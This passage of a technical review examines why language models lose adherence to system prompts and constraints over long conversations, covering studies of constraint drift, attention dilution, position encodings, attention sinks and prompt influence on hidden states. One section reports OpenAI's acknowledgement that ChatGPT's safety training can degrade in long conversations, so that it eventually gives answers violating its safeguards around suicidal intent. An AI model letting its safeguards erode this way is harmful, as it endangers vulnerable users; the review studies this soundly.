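A model that breaks an instruction may no longer be able to retrieve it, or may retrieve it but give it too little weight. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested these possibilities with 38 research briefs, each containing five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. Seven models wrote a proposal and revised it over six turns as the user asked them to make it more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, the model was asked to restate the brief in a separate copy of the conversation.

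The models restated the constraints with 97.3% accuracy, yet many of their proposals broke or stretched them. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, models restated the brief correctly but broke or stretched a constraint in 7.9% (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) of conversations. Opus labeled most of these cases as stretching a constraint rather than clearly violating it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Human raters found clear violations in 7.7% of proposals written in one turn and 36.6% of those revised under pressure.

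Conversation length lowered adherence less than pressure did. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 for proposals written in one turn, 3.66 after six turns in which the user said only "Continue", and 3.45 after six turns of pressure. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

These results show that the constraints were still accessible, but the model could still have attended to them less. A direct question about the brief strongly prompts the model to attend to it, while a request for more novelty may not. The same constraint could therefore receive much attention in one case and little in the other. Kruthof similarly distinguishes between whether a constraint is available and how much weight it has during writing.

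### Does drift continue or level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift settles at a stable level. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B with GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn, they measured how much each model's next-word probabilities differed from GPT-4.1's, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

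In one eight-turn test, the models had to give three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more casual style. In the other, they played customers of an airline or a shop for up to ten turns. There, the gap to GPT-4.1 varied fairly little, and ratings of the replies were stable or rose slightly. But the ratings averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5, so the models may have settled at a mediocre level.

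For the bullet-point test, Dongre and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to the gap $D_t$ at turn $t$:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t$$

If $b$ is negative, a large gap tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow. The gap should then settle where the change is zero, at $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 70B, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so the gap should settle at about 14.8. The slope $b$ was negative for every model.

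Ordinary fluctuations also produce a negative slope, so a negative slope is weak evidence of a stable level. The sequence 10, 14, 11, 15, 12, 16, 13, 17 rises by one every two turns, but because high and low values alternate, the equation gives a slope of −1.5 and a supposed stable level of 13.7. With only eight turns, the fit cannot distinguish a slow rise from a plateau. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the goal, the fitted slope was −2.44, which, taken literally, means that the gap swings more widely with every turn.

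Because drift is measured as the gap between the tested model and GPT-4.1, it could also stay level while adherence to the instruction declined. This would happen if both models departed from the goal in the same way.

Other studies have found plateaus without using this equation. In Kruthof's test, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that broke or stretched a constraint jumped from 42.1% in the first turn to 78.9% in the second, then rose only to 86.8% by the fifth. The proposals kept growing more complex, which is another kind of drift. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) measures the quality of answers to real patients' medical questions, not adherence to a prompt. It found that GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the third and then stayed near 60.

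Most of the evidence for a continuing decline comes from longer conversations, especially SEQUOR's 50-turn conversations. A plateau over eight turns is compatible with a decline over 50 if the later losses are slow. A constant risk of error could also produce the decline, as it could in long answers. If models never followed a rule again after breaking it, a 0.6% risk of breaking it on each turn would lower average accuracy by about 26% over 50 turns.

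Some evidence suggests that lapses persist. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on eight-turn coding tasks with changing requirements. In 40–73% of tasks, the code lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A constant risk of lapsing does not explain all of SEQUOR's results, though, because accuracy often fell faster after a constraint had been replaced. Tracking individual conversations instead of averages would show how often models recover.

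### Loss of trained behaviour

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT. Its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI did not publish failure rates or say how long such conversations were.

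Safety training differs from a system prompt because it changes the model's weights, which take part in computing every token, however long the conversation is. New text cannot take attention away from weights as it can from a written instruction. A long conversation could still weaken trained behaviour, because the training may have included too few long conversations or the model may imitate earlier replies that had already become less careful.

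Attention could still matter for the facts that should trigger the safeguard. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts early on and later asks a question that sounds harmless, the model has to connect the two messages. The early message is ordinary text in the context, so it competes with other text for attention, just as a system prompt does.

OpenAI has since said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further changes to the company's policies and training. In internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. These tests focused on situations where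 the danger became clear only gradually, so the gains may reflect better recognition of risk as well as longer-lasting safeguards.

Training also affects how long a written prompt keeps its influence. Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further with human feedback. The chat version paid more attention to the system prompt, but its attention still declined over the conversation. They believe instruction drift ultimately arises because models are trained on continuous text or single exchanges but used in open-ended conversations.

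## Why does a fixed prompt lose its share of attention?

In several of the studies above, attention to a prompt fell as the text after it grew. Attention dilution under a joint softmax partly explains this. How fast the prompt's share falls, and whether it has to fall much at realistic lengths, depends on the logits the model learned to produce and on how it represents position.

### The share of a prefix in a growing text

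If an attention head gives every token in a sequence of *l* tokens the same logit, each token gets 1/*l* of the attention, and a prefix of *p* tokens gets *p*/*l*. Yang and colleagues state this formally in *LaPA²*, assuming that the logits at all positions follow the same distribution. For a fixed prefix, the expected share therefore halves whenever the total length doubles.

Real heads favour some tokens over others. Let *C* be the average exponentiated logit in the prefix divided by the average in the rest of the text. Each prefix token then counts as much as *C* ordinary tokens, so

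$$\text{share} = \frac{Cp}{Cp + l - p}$$

If all prefix tokens have one logit and all other tokens another, *C* = 10 means that the prefix logit is higher by ln 10, or about 2.3. The table shows the result for a 20-token prefix, the length of the trained prefixes in the *LaPA²* topic tests.

| Total length | Share with C = 1 | Share with C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 31% | 82% |
| 512 tokens | 3.9% | 29% |
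| 8,192 tokens | 0.24% | 2.4% |

A constant advantage delays the loss but doesn't stop it. In a long text, the prompt's share of attention with *C* = 10 is nearly ten times its share with *C* = 1, but both shares fall by about half each time the text doubles in length.

A longer prefix starts with a larger share of attention. Li and Liang got the best results with 10 trained vectors for turning tables into sentences and 200 for summarising. With *C* = 1, a prefix of 200 vectors would still hold 2.4% of the attention at 8,192 tokens, about ten times as much as a prefix of 20.

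Words added to a written prefix help less if they carry no information about the attribute. In 256-token texts, Air-Decoding produced the right sentiment 94.0% of the time with prefixes like "Very positive:", 86.5% with "Positive:" and 78.5% with "A positive text:". Yang and colleagues suggest that "A" and "text" draw attention away from "positive". Some of the phrases may also suggest a favourable text more strongly than others.

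### The advantage needed to resist dilution

The prefix keeps half of the attention if *Cp* equals *l* − *p*. The logit advantage this requires is

$$\ln\frac{l-p}{p}$$

For 20 tokens, that is 0.8 at a total length of 64, 3.2 at 512, 6.0 at 8,192 and 10.8 at one million. Each doubling of the length adds only about 0.7, so a head does not need very large logits to keep attending to a prompt over a long text.

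However, a fixed advantage large enough to hold a head's attention on the prefix in a long text would leave almost none for the text in a short one. If an advantage of 6.0 keeps half of the head's attention on the prefix at 8,192 tokens, the same advantage would put 94% there at 512 tokens and more than 99% at 64. To balance attention between the prefix and the text at every length, the advantage would have to grow as the text gets longer.

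Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this growth has a limit. A trained model has fixed weights and a finite vocabulary, so the vectors entering its attention layers are bounded, and so are the logits. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, no token among *n* can have a share above $e^{\delta}/n$. The share of any fixed set of tokens therefore approaches zero as *n* grows.

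They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head attended sharply to the right item in sets of that size, but its attention spread over more and more items as the researchers repeatedly doubled the set size.

To measure how wide the spread δ is in practice, Veličković and colleagues gave two large language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74.

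In the best case, every prefix token has the head's highest logit and every other token has its lowest. A 20-token prefix would then keep at least half of the attention up to about 5,900 tokens with the average logit spread in Gemma 2B, and up to about 52 million with the largest spread. In real heads the prefix will keep less attention, because ordinary text contains high-scoring tokens too. One token with a logit 5 above the rest receives as much attention as 148 of them.

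Xiang found that training widens the spread of the logits. In Pythia-160m, the median spread rose from about 2 before training to 17 to 18 in the first three layers, and to much larger values in deeper layers. At a spread of 17, the proof's upper bound on a 20-token prompt's share of attention stays above 100% at any length the model can process, so the proof does not require the share to fall within that range. But a wide spread does not mean that the prompt has the advantage, because a few very high or very low logits anywhere in the context can produce it.

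Dilution is therefore certain if the text grows without end, but a trained head can resist it at practical lengths. Whether heads actually do so has to be measured.

### How well the formula fits

Yang and colleagues measured GPT-2 Medium's attention to the prefix as it generated 512 tokens under each of three prefix methods. They fitted a curve of the form $K/(t+D)$ to each method's measurements, where *t* is the number of generated tokens and *K* and *D* are fitted constants. They describe the average R² (a measure of how closely a curve fits the data) as high but give no value in the text.

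The formula for the share helps to interpret this. If the opening that the model continues has *o* tokens, there are *o* + *t* tokens outside the prefix after *t* steps, and the share becomes

$$\frac{Cp}{t + o + Cp}$$

This is the fitted curve with *K* = *Cp* and *D* = *o* + *Cp*. A good match suggests that the prefix's advantage stayed roughly constant as the text grew. Any constant *C* gives a curve of this shape, so the match doesn't show that prefix and text had similar logits. Yang and colleagues note that the share falls at least as fast as 1/*l* as long as *C* stays below some limit.

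The fit is not a strict test, because a formula with two adjustable constants can match many smoothly falling curves over 512 tokens, including some that fall a little faster or slower than 1/*l*. Individual heads can also behave very differently even when the total for the whole model fits the curve.

Other measurements suggest that *C* does change. When models wrote diaries in the VOLTBench study, attention to the constraints jumped at the start of each entry, so *C* must have risen there. In the instruction-drift study, attention to the system prompt stayed nearly level within each reply, even as the reply added tokens. Early in a conversation, attention could stay level only if *C* grew as the reply got longer.

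### What the share does to a layer's output

The share calculated above is the prefix's weight, λ, in the formula He and colleagues derived for a head's output. With 20 prefix tokens and *C* = 10, λ falls from 0.82 at 64 tokens to 0.024 at 8,192, where the output is almost the same as it would be without the prefix.

He et al. compare prefix-tuning with adapters, which are small trained networks inserted into a model's layers. The two have nearly the same mathematical form, with the prefix's keys and values in place of the adapter's two weight matrices. But an adapter adds its contribution to the layer's output without the weights λ and 1 − λ, so more text does not automatically shrink it. This suggests that the joint softmax causes the dilution, rather than the storage of a control signal in a few trained vectors.

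A prefix also has limits that do not depend on length. Within a layer, it cannot redirect attention from one word of the text to another. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) confirmed this in the first layer of LLaMA.

A one-token prefix always shifts the attention head's output towards the same vector, and the text affects only how far. A longer prefix could shift the output towards different vectors for different texts, but Petrov and colleagues found that the division of attention among the prefix tokens stayed nearly constant whatever the input.

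A transformer with one layer and one head, trained to sort digits in ascending order, sorted 91% of sequences without error. Retraining all of its weights for descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training only a one-token prefix gave 0%. To sort in descending order, the head must attend to the largest digits first, and the prefix could not shift its attention away from the smallest.

The prefix worked well when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer model with four heads on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The model scored 22–25% on each task when nothing indicated which one to do, and 90–98% when given a prefix trained for that task.

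These experiments used a single layer, so the prefix had no higher layers in which to redirect attention. In *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), the same three researchers consider how much a prompt can do if the pretrained weights are suitable. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless finds limits that only changing the weights can overcome. It treats a prompt as evidence from which the model infers what kind of text it is dealing with, and such evidence cannot specify some target tasks.

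These limits should matter little for sentiment or topic, since a pretrained model can already write favourable reviews and sports news. The prefix only has to select one of these behaviours, but it must keep doing so as its share of attention shrinks.

### Position encodings

In the formula above, only the number of tokens matters. Position encodings can add an effect of distance by changing the logits.

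A linear bias, as in the ALiBi encoding, adds to the loss from dilution by subtracting a fixed amount *m* from the logit for every token of distance. With *m* = 0.01, the logits of a prompt 500 tokens back fall by 5, which multiplies its weight by 0.007. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that, with such a bias, attention within a layer falls exponentially with distance.

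Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is more common in large language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token, and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian.

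If a query and a key point in the same direction on the slowest pair before rotation, they are 0.05 radians apart at a distance of 512 tokens, where their product keeps 99.9% of its original value, and 0.82 radians apart at 8,192 tokens, where it keeps 68%. But if they start 0.82 radians apart, with the offset opposite to the one rotation adds, rotation brings them together, and their product rises from 68% of its maximum to 100% at 8,192 tokens.

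Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, dispute the claim by rotary encoding's inventors that it makes attention decay with distance. They point out that the usual demonstration sets all queries and keys to the same constant vector. When they drew the entries of these vectors at random from a normal distribution, the average logit did not change with distance. They also proved that, for any query and any chosen distance, some key gets the most attention at exactly that distance.

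In Gemma 7B, most heads rely mainly on the slow pairs, but a few use the fast ones to attend to a fixed position, such as the previous token. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with this.

Wu and colleagues derive a decay for rotary encoding. Their main analysis covers the simplest case, in which the model uses only the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions and the queries and keys start out nearly aligned. The decay in this case is much gentler than the one from a linear bias. An appendix gives further results for the general case. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still gives the older view, describing long-term decay as a property of rotary encoding.

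The two results are compatible because they assume different queries and keys. Random vectors are no more realistic than identical ones, so the only way to tell whether rotary encoding weakens attention to a particular prompt is to measure the logits that trained heads assign to it at different distances. Rotary encoding is unlikely to explain much of the fading in texts of 512 tokens, since the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions have barely turned by then. It cannot explain the fading in GPT-2, which uses a different position encoding.

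This effect could matter more over much longer texts. Barbero and colleagues proved that even the slow pairs cannot carry information reliably over an unlimited distance, because they eventually turn too far. Leaving some of the slowest pairs unrotated improved the performance of 2-billion-parameter models.

### The causal mask and early tokens

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, favours the start of the sequence. If each token in a three-token sequence divides its attention equally among the tokens it can read, then after one layer the third token's state draws a third of its content from each of the three.

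In the second layer, the third token again averages all three states. The first token's state still contains only itself, but the second token's state is now half first token, and the third token's is one-third first token. The third token's new state is therefore 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After another layer, the first token's share rises to 79%.

Wu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model made only of attention layers, this process continues until the first token accounts for everything. This holds even when attention is uneven, because softmax gives every readable token a share above zero, so some of the first token's content always gets through.

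By the same calculation, with equal attention, a 20-token prefix accounts for 3.9% of the last token's state after one layer at 512 tokens, and 16% after two. At 8,192 tokens, the figures are 0.24% and 1.7%. The second layer raises the prefix's share considerably, but the share after two layers still falls by about nine-tenths between the two lengths. Wu and colleagues increase the number of layers at a fixed length, whereas during generation the text grows and the number of layers stays fixed. Xiang's bound on hidden states covers the generation case.

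The advantage also goes mainly to the first token, which may be a start-of-text marker rather than part of the instruction. Wu and colleagues show that under a prefix mask, which lets every prefix token read the whole prefix, the advantage extends to all the prefix tokens.

A linear bias works against the causal mask. In Wu and colleagues' approximation, a token has the most influence at a distance of about

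$$\frac{\text{number of layers}}{e^{m}-1}$$

With 24 layers and *m* = 0.01, a token's influence peaks at a distance of about 2,400 tokens. Nearer tokens have less influence because they have fewer indirect routes to the current position, and farther tokens have less because the bias reduces attention to them more.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions with small networks that had to match an item to one of eight earlier items. Deeper networks favoured early items more, even though the training data had no such bias. Both encodings reduced the bias, the linear one more strongly. These results support the direction of the effects, but lists of eight items give little evidence of their size over thousands of tokens.

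### Attention sinks

Trained models often give a large share of attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that softmax makes a head distribute all its attention even when no token is useful, and the sink receives the excess. In earlier experiments that Wu and colleagues discuss, replacing softmax with a function that can give a token zero weight reduced the effect. With a prefix mask, sinks appeared on all the prefix tokens.

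If the first token of the prompt is the sink, the prompt's measured share will exaggerate how much of the instruction reaches the text. If the sink is instead a separate start-of-text marker, it lowers the prompt's share, mostly when the text is short. Suppose the marker has 1,000 times the weight of any other token. A 20-token prefix then gets 1.9% of the attention when there are 64 tokens besides the marker, 1.3% when there are 512 and 0.22% when there are 8,192. Without the marker, the shares would be 31%, 3.9% and 0.24%.

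The sink thus takes most of the prompt's attention at the start, which makes the later decline look shallow. Attention to the prompt can therefore be low and almost level over the first few hundred tokens even if dilution is occurring.

Attention sinks do not seem to start the prompt's loss of attention. In Pythia-160m, Xiang found that the prompt's effect on the hidden states began to fade between 128 and 512 training steps. After 1,000 steps, the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention. This timing comes from one small model.

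### Early position and growing length

In recall tests, models often find a fact more reliably at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle, which produces a U-shaped accuracy curve. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) tests this by having models retrieve one value from a list of 50 key-value pairs. It traces the differences in accuracy largely to attention patterns. Changing the causal mask in early layers altered the bias in later ones, and part of the bias came from numbers in the hidden state that rise or fall steadily with position.

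The training data also shape the curve. Wu and colleagues' small network produced a U-shaped curve only when the answers in its training data came at the first and last positions, and not when they were spread evenly.

A system prompt is at the favourable left end of the U-shaped curve. But the curve compares positions in inputs of the same length, so it cannot show whether a rule at the start keeps its influence as the text doubles. For a prompt at the start, the table separates the comparison across positions from the comparison across lengths.

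| Factor | Against a later position in the same text | As more text follows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the softmax | Neutral | Hurts |
| Linear bias | Hurts | Hurts |
| Rotary encoding | Depends on learned queries and keys | Depends on learned queries and keys |
| Causal mask over several layers | Helps, especially the first token | Slows the loss |
| Sink on a separate start marker | Neutral | Lowers the share but flattens its decline |
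| Training data with answers at both ends | Helps | Unknown |

A prompt placed early can therefore have more influence than the same words placed later, but it still loses attention as the conversation continues. To keep its share constant, its logit advantage over other tokens would have to grow with the length of the context. Standard attention does not do this automatically, so the model has to learn it or a designer has to add it.

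## Does less attention mean less influence?

A prompt can lose attention without losing as much influence. The tokens written after it have already attended to it, so later tokens can pick up its effect from them. This indirect route is called relay. Attention can also overstate influence, because an attention sink draws a large share of attention but adds little information. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang therefore measured the prompt's effect on the hidden states themselves.

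### Two prompts, one text

Xiang ran each model twice on the same human-written passage, with a different prompt before it each time. The prompt offset at each position in the passage is the difference between the two runs' hidden states. Since only the prompts differ, any offset must come from them.

The main test used 400 pairs of prompts, with 100 pairs of each kind:

- a sentence and the same sentence with one word replaced
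- two paraphrases
- an English sentence and its French translation
- two unrelated sentences.

Most prompts had about 30 tokens. Xiang followed each pair with eight passages from Wikipedia articles and averaged the offset over them, which isolates the part that does not depend on the passage. The models came from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang measured the offset up to 1,024 tokens after the prompt in Pythia and 2,048 in Qwen2.5.

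### How fast the offset shrinks

The offset fell roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. A larger α means a faster decline. The table gives α averaged over the four kinds of pair.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, deepest layer measured | Trained, first layer | Trained, deepest layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
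| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | – | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, most values of α for trained models lie between 0.55 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, the offset shrinks by about a third each time the distance doubles, and by 75% between 100 and 1,000 tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the share of a 28-token prompt would fall by 88% over the same distance. Influence therefore falls along with attention, but somewhat more slowly than it would under an even split.

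The untrained models forgot more slowly. With α = 0.36, the offset loses only 56% between 100 and 1,000 tokens.

The rate at which the offset shrank barely depended on how much the prompts differed. In the deepest measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences, although the unrelated sentences produced a larger initial offset. The offset between paraphrases shrank a little more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

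The content of the passage mattered more. When Xiang shuffled the sentences of the passages, α for a one-word change in the deepest measured layer of trained Pythia-1b dropped from 0.60 to 0.48. Shuffling made almost no difference to untrained Pythia-160m. Coherent text may give the trained model more relevant material to attend to, which would draw attention away from the prompt sooner, but Xiang did not test this explanation.

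These prompts were ordinary sentences unrelated to the passages. Ignoring an unrelated sentence from 1,000 tokens ago can help a model predict text well. An instruction such as "Always reply in French" stays relevant, so its effect might fade more slowly. The trained models in this test had also not been trained to follow instructions.

### Direct reading and relay

In the first layer, the passage's tokens can't relay information about the prompt, because they enter that layer with identical states in both runs. Any offset there comes from direct attention to the prompt. From the second layer on, the passage's tokens carry some information about the prompt, which other tokens can get by attending to them.

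Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and the two prompts, each 20 tokens long, differ by 1 at every token. After the first layer, the 100th token of the passage has an offset of 20/120, or 0.17, and the 1,000th has an offset of 0.02. In the second layer, each token attends to the prompt again and also averages in the offsets of the passage tokens up to and including itself.

| Contribution in the second layer | 100th token | 1,000th token | Loss |
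|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 0.167 | 0.020 | 88% |
| Relay | 0.295 | 0.077 | 74% |

The prompt's relayed influence falls more slowly because every later token can still attend to the passage's early tokens, which absorbed the most from the prompt. Each additional layer allows another round of relay.

With one adjustable strength per layer, this simple model closely reproduced the measured curves in all 15 layers that Xiang fitted in untrained Pythia-1b. Its estimate of the prompt length from the first-layer curve was 28.8 tokens, close to the true average of 25.7. The model does not fit the first layers of untrained Qwen2.5, and Xiang has no comparable formula for trained models.

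### The theorem

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the offset. For a prompt of *P* tokens and a model with *L* layers, the offset in the last layer satisfies

$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

where $C_L$ is a constant that depends on the model. For long texts, this is $O\big(P(\log t)^{L-1}/t\big)$. The logarithm grows much more slowly than *t*, so the offset must approach zero eventually, even with relay. The earlier proof by Veličković and colleagues covered only the direct share of attention.

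The theorem applies to the common design in which each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard length before using it. It needs two conditions:

- The attention logits must be bounded, as they always are in this design.
- The states must not come close to zero before rescaling, since rescaling a tiny vector would magnify tiny differences. Xiang checked this on sequences of about 1,000 tokens but did not prove it for all texts.

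The theorem does not cover ALiBi, whose distance penalty has no limit, or models in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

The proof follows the offset $\delta_l(i)$ at the *i*-th token of the passage from layer to layer:

$$\delta_l(i) \le a\,\frac{P}{i} + b\,m_{l-1}(i) + c\,\delta_{l-1}(i)$$

Here $m_{l-1}(i)$ is the average offset of the first *i* passage tokens in the layer below, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. The first term is direct reading, the second is relay and the third is the offset that the token already had. The first layer has only direct reading, so the offset is at most a constant times *P/i*. The second layer averages these offsets over all tokens up to *i*. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*i* is about ln *i*, the average is about *P* ln *i* / *i*. Each further layer can add another factor of ln *i*, so *L* layers give up to *L* − 1 factors.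 With perfectly even attention the offset does decay this slowly, so no proof could remove the logarithms.

The limit is almost uninformative about trained models at practical lengths, because it applies only when *t* is far larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where Δ is the spread of the logits. With the spread of about 17 already reported for the early layers of trained Pythia-160m, the threshold for a 28-token prompt is about 680 million tokens, while the model can process 2,048. The logarithms also matter at these lengths. For a 12-layer model, the right-hand side of the bound falls by only 58% between 100 and 1,000 tokens, less than the measured offset does. The theorem proves that forgetting must happen in the limit, and the measured exponents are separate evidence about how fast it happens in practice.

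### Over-squashing and the advantage of early tokens

Work on over-squashing seems at first to suggest that a prompt at the start of the text should have an advantage over later tokens, despite its distance. Over-squashing is the loss of information when the contributions of many tokens must pass into one hidden state. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) bounded how strongly the final state can respond to each input token by adding up all the attention paths between them. An early token has far more paths than a late one. When they asked Gemini 1.5 to copy a digit from a long row of ones, it found a zero at the start more easily than a zero at the end, and it was already getting the last digit wrong at 300 digits.

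As the previous section showed, this advantage over other tokens does not stop the prompt as a whole from losing influence. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how influence is distributed in an untrained model. With *H* attention layers and nothing else, the influence of a token at relative position *x*, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 is the end, is proportional to

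$$\frac{(\ln 1/x)^{H-1}}{(H-1)!}$$

With two layers, each token of a 20-token prompt has 4.2 times the influence of an average token in a text of 512 tokens, and 7.0 times in a text of 8,192. The prompt's total influence still falls by about nine-tenths between those lengths, as in the earlier two-layer calculation. The same powers of the logarithm appear in Xiang's theorem.

### What training changes

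Xiang split what each attention layer adds into a part read directly from the prompt and a part relayed through the passage, to measure how much of the offset came through each route. In the deepest measured layer of untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 97% of the late offset and hardly decayed, with an α of 0.01, compared with 0.68 for direct reading.

Training weakened relay early. Between steps 128 and 512, α for the whole offset in that layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68, close to its final value. At step 512, relay had an α of 0.38. Attention also became much less even over the same period, so tokens no longer took in a little information from every earlier token. The first layer did not change until after step 1,000.

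Attention sinks may reduce relay further once they form. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, changed one word in an input to Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much less to the other tokens' hidden states when the start-of-text marker was present. Without the marker, the attention heads spread their attention more evenly and mixed the tokens more. On this account, sinks keep the tokens' states from mixing too much, which would also limit how far a prompt's effect can travel from token to token.

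In the fully trained model, the two routes partly cancel. Direct reading had an α of 0.41 and relay 0.23, but their sum had an α of 0.63, so it decayed faster than either. Suppose direct reading contributes 10 and relay contributes −4. If the distance grew tenfold, these would shrink to 3.9 and −2.4, and their sum would fall by three-quarters, from 6 to 1.5. Xiang considers only the sum reliable at this stage, partly because any attention that leaves the prompt has to go to the passage, which links the two measurements.

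Attention weights are therefore a poor guide to influence. In the untrained model, they don't capture relay, which carries most of the effect, so the prompt's influence appears to fade faster than it does. In the trained model, much of the attention on the prompt goes to its first token and to punctuation, which carry little specific information. The weights predicted the measured decay only around steps 512 to 1,000. This makes the attention curves in earlier sections weaker evidence for a loss of control.

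The curves can still show effects of position. In the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt fell as 1/*t* on average up to 2,048 tokens, as expected from dilution, but it swung about 30% above and below that trend. The swings may come from rotary encoding, though Xiang has not linked them to its frequencies. They coincided with the offset decaying markedly more slowly over the last doubling of length.

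### Restoring the lost attention

If dilution causes the fading, cancelling the dilution should stop it. Xiang tested this by raising the prompt's logits by ln(*n/P*), where *n* is the number of tokens the current token can read and *P* is the number of prompt tokens. For a 28-token prompt, this multiplies each prompt token's weight by about 3.6 when *n* is 100 and by 36 when *n* is 1,000. If attention were otherwise even, the prompt would then receive roughly half of it at both lengths. In a second version, Xiang fitted the increase to each head separately.

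The table gives α in the deepest measured layer of Pythia-160m. Zero means no fading, and a negative value means that the effect grew.

| Training steps | No boost | Same boost in every head | Boost fitted to each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 512 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 143,000 (fully trained) | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

In the fully trained model, the uniform boost reduced the loss between 100 and 1,000 tokens from 78% to 44%.

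A boost this large could have changed the result just by disrupting the model. As a control, Xiang applied the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage, which lowered α only from 0.65 to 0.53. Some reduction is unsurprising, since those tokens carry some information from the prompt. Both boosts also worsened the model's predictions of the passage by similar amounts. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose by 16% with the prompt boost and 10% with the control. The boosts fitted to each head raised it by 140% or more.

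Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The result for the untrained network strongly supports this, because a boost of exactly the predicted size removed nearly all the decay. The evidence from the trained network is weaker, because a strong enough boost could also offset a loss with some other cause, and the fitted boost overcorrected in several layers. The experiment measured hidden states in a small model, so it does not show whether restoring attention improves obedience. Xiang tested that separately on chat models.

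### From hidden states to word choice

A large offset may leave the next word unchanged, while a small one may change it if two words are almost equally likely. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, directly measured the prompt's effect on word probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 topics, then fed it the same poems under different prompts and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. One prompt reworded the request for a poem, and another presented the poem and asked for a rating.

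On average, the probability of a token changed by 0.010 when the request was reworded and by 0.034 when it became a request for a rating. The effect of the rating request faded as the poem went on. Its fitted curve falls by about half, from about 0.041 at the 10th token to 0.020 at the 100th. The curve for the reworded request falls by about a quarter, so some of the decline may reflect how the poems themselves change.

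The data do not show whether the effect would disappear in a longer text. The curve levels off at an estimated floor of 0.0016, but the uncertainty range runs from zero to 0.0165, and the upper end is most of the effect remaining at 100 tokens. For some other pairs of prompts, the estimated floor was clearly above zero. In two of the four other models, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect of asking for a rating also stayed well above the effect of rewording. A floor within 100 tokens does not contradict the theorem, which limits the effect only in far longer texts.

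### What the generated text carries forward

Both studies hold the text fixed. When a model writes freely, the prompt can keep affecting the output through the words it has already shaped, even after its trace in the hidden state has weakened.

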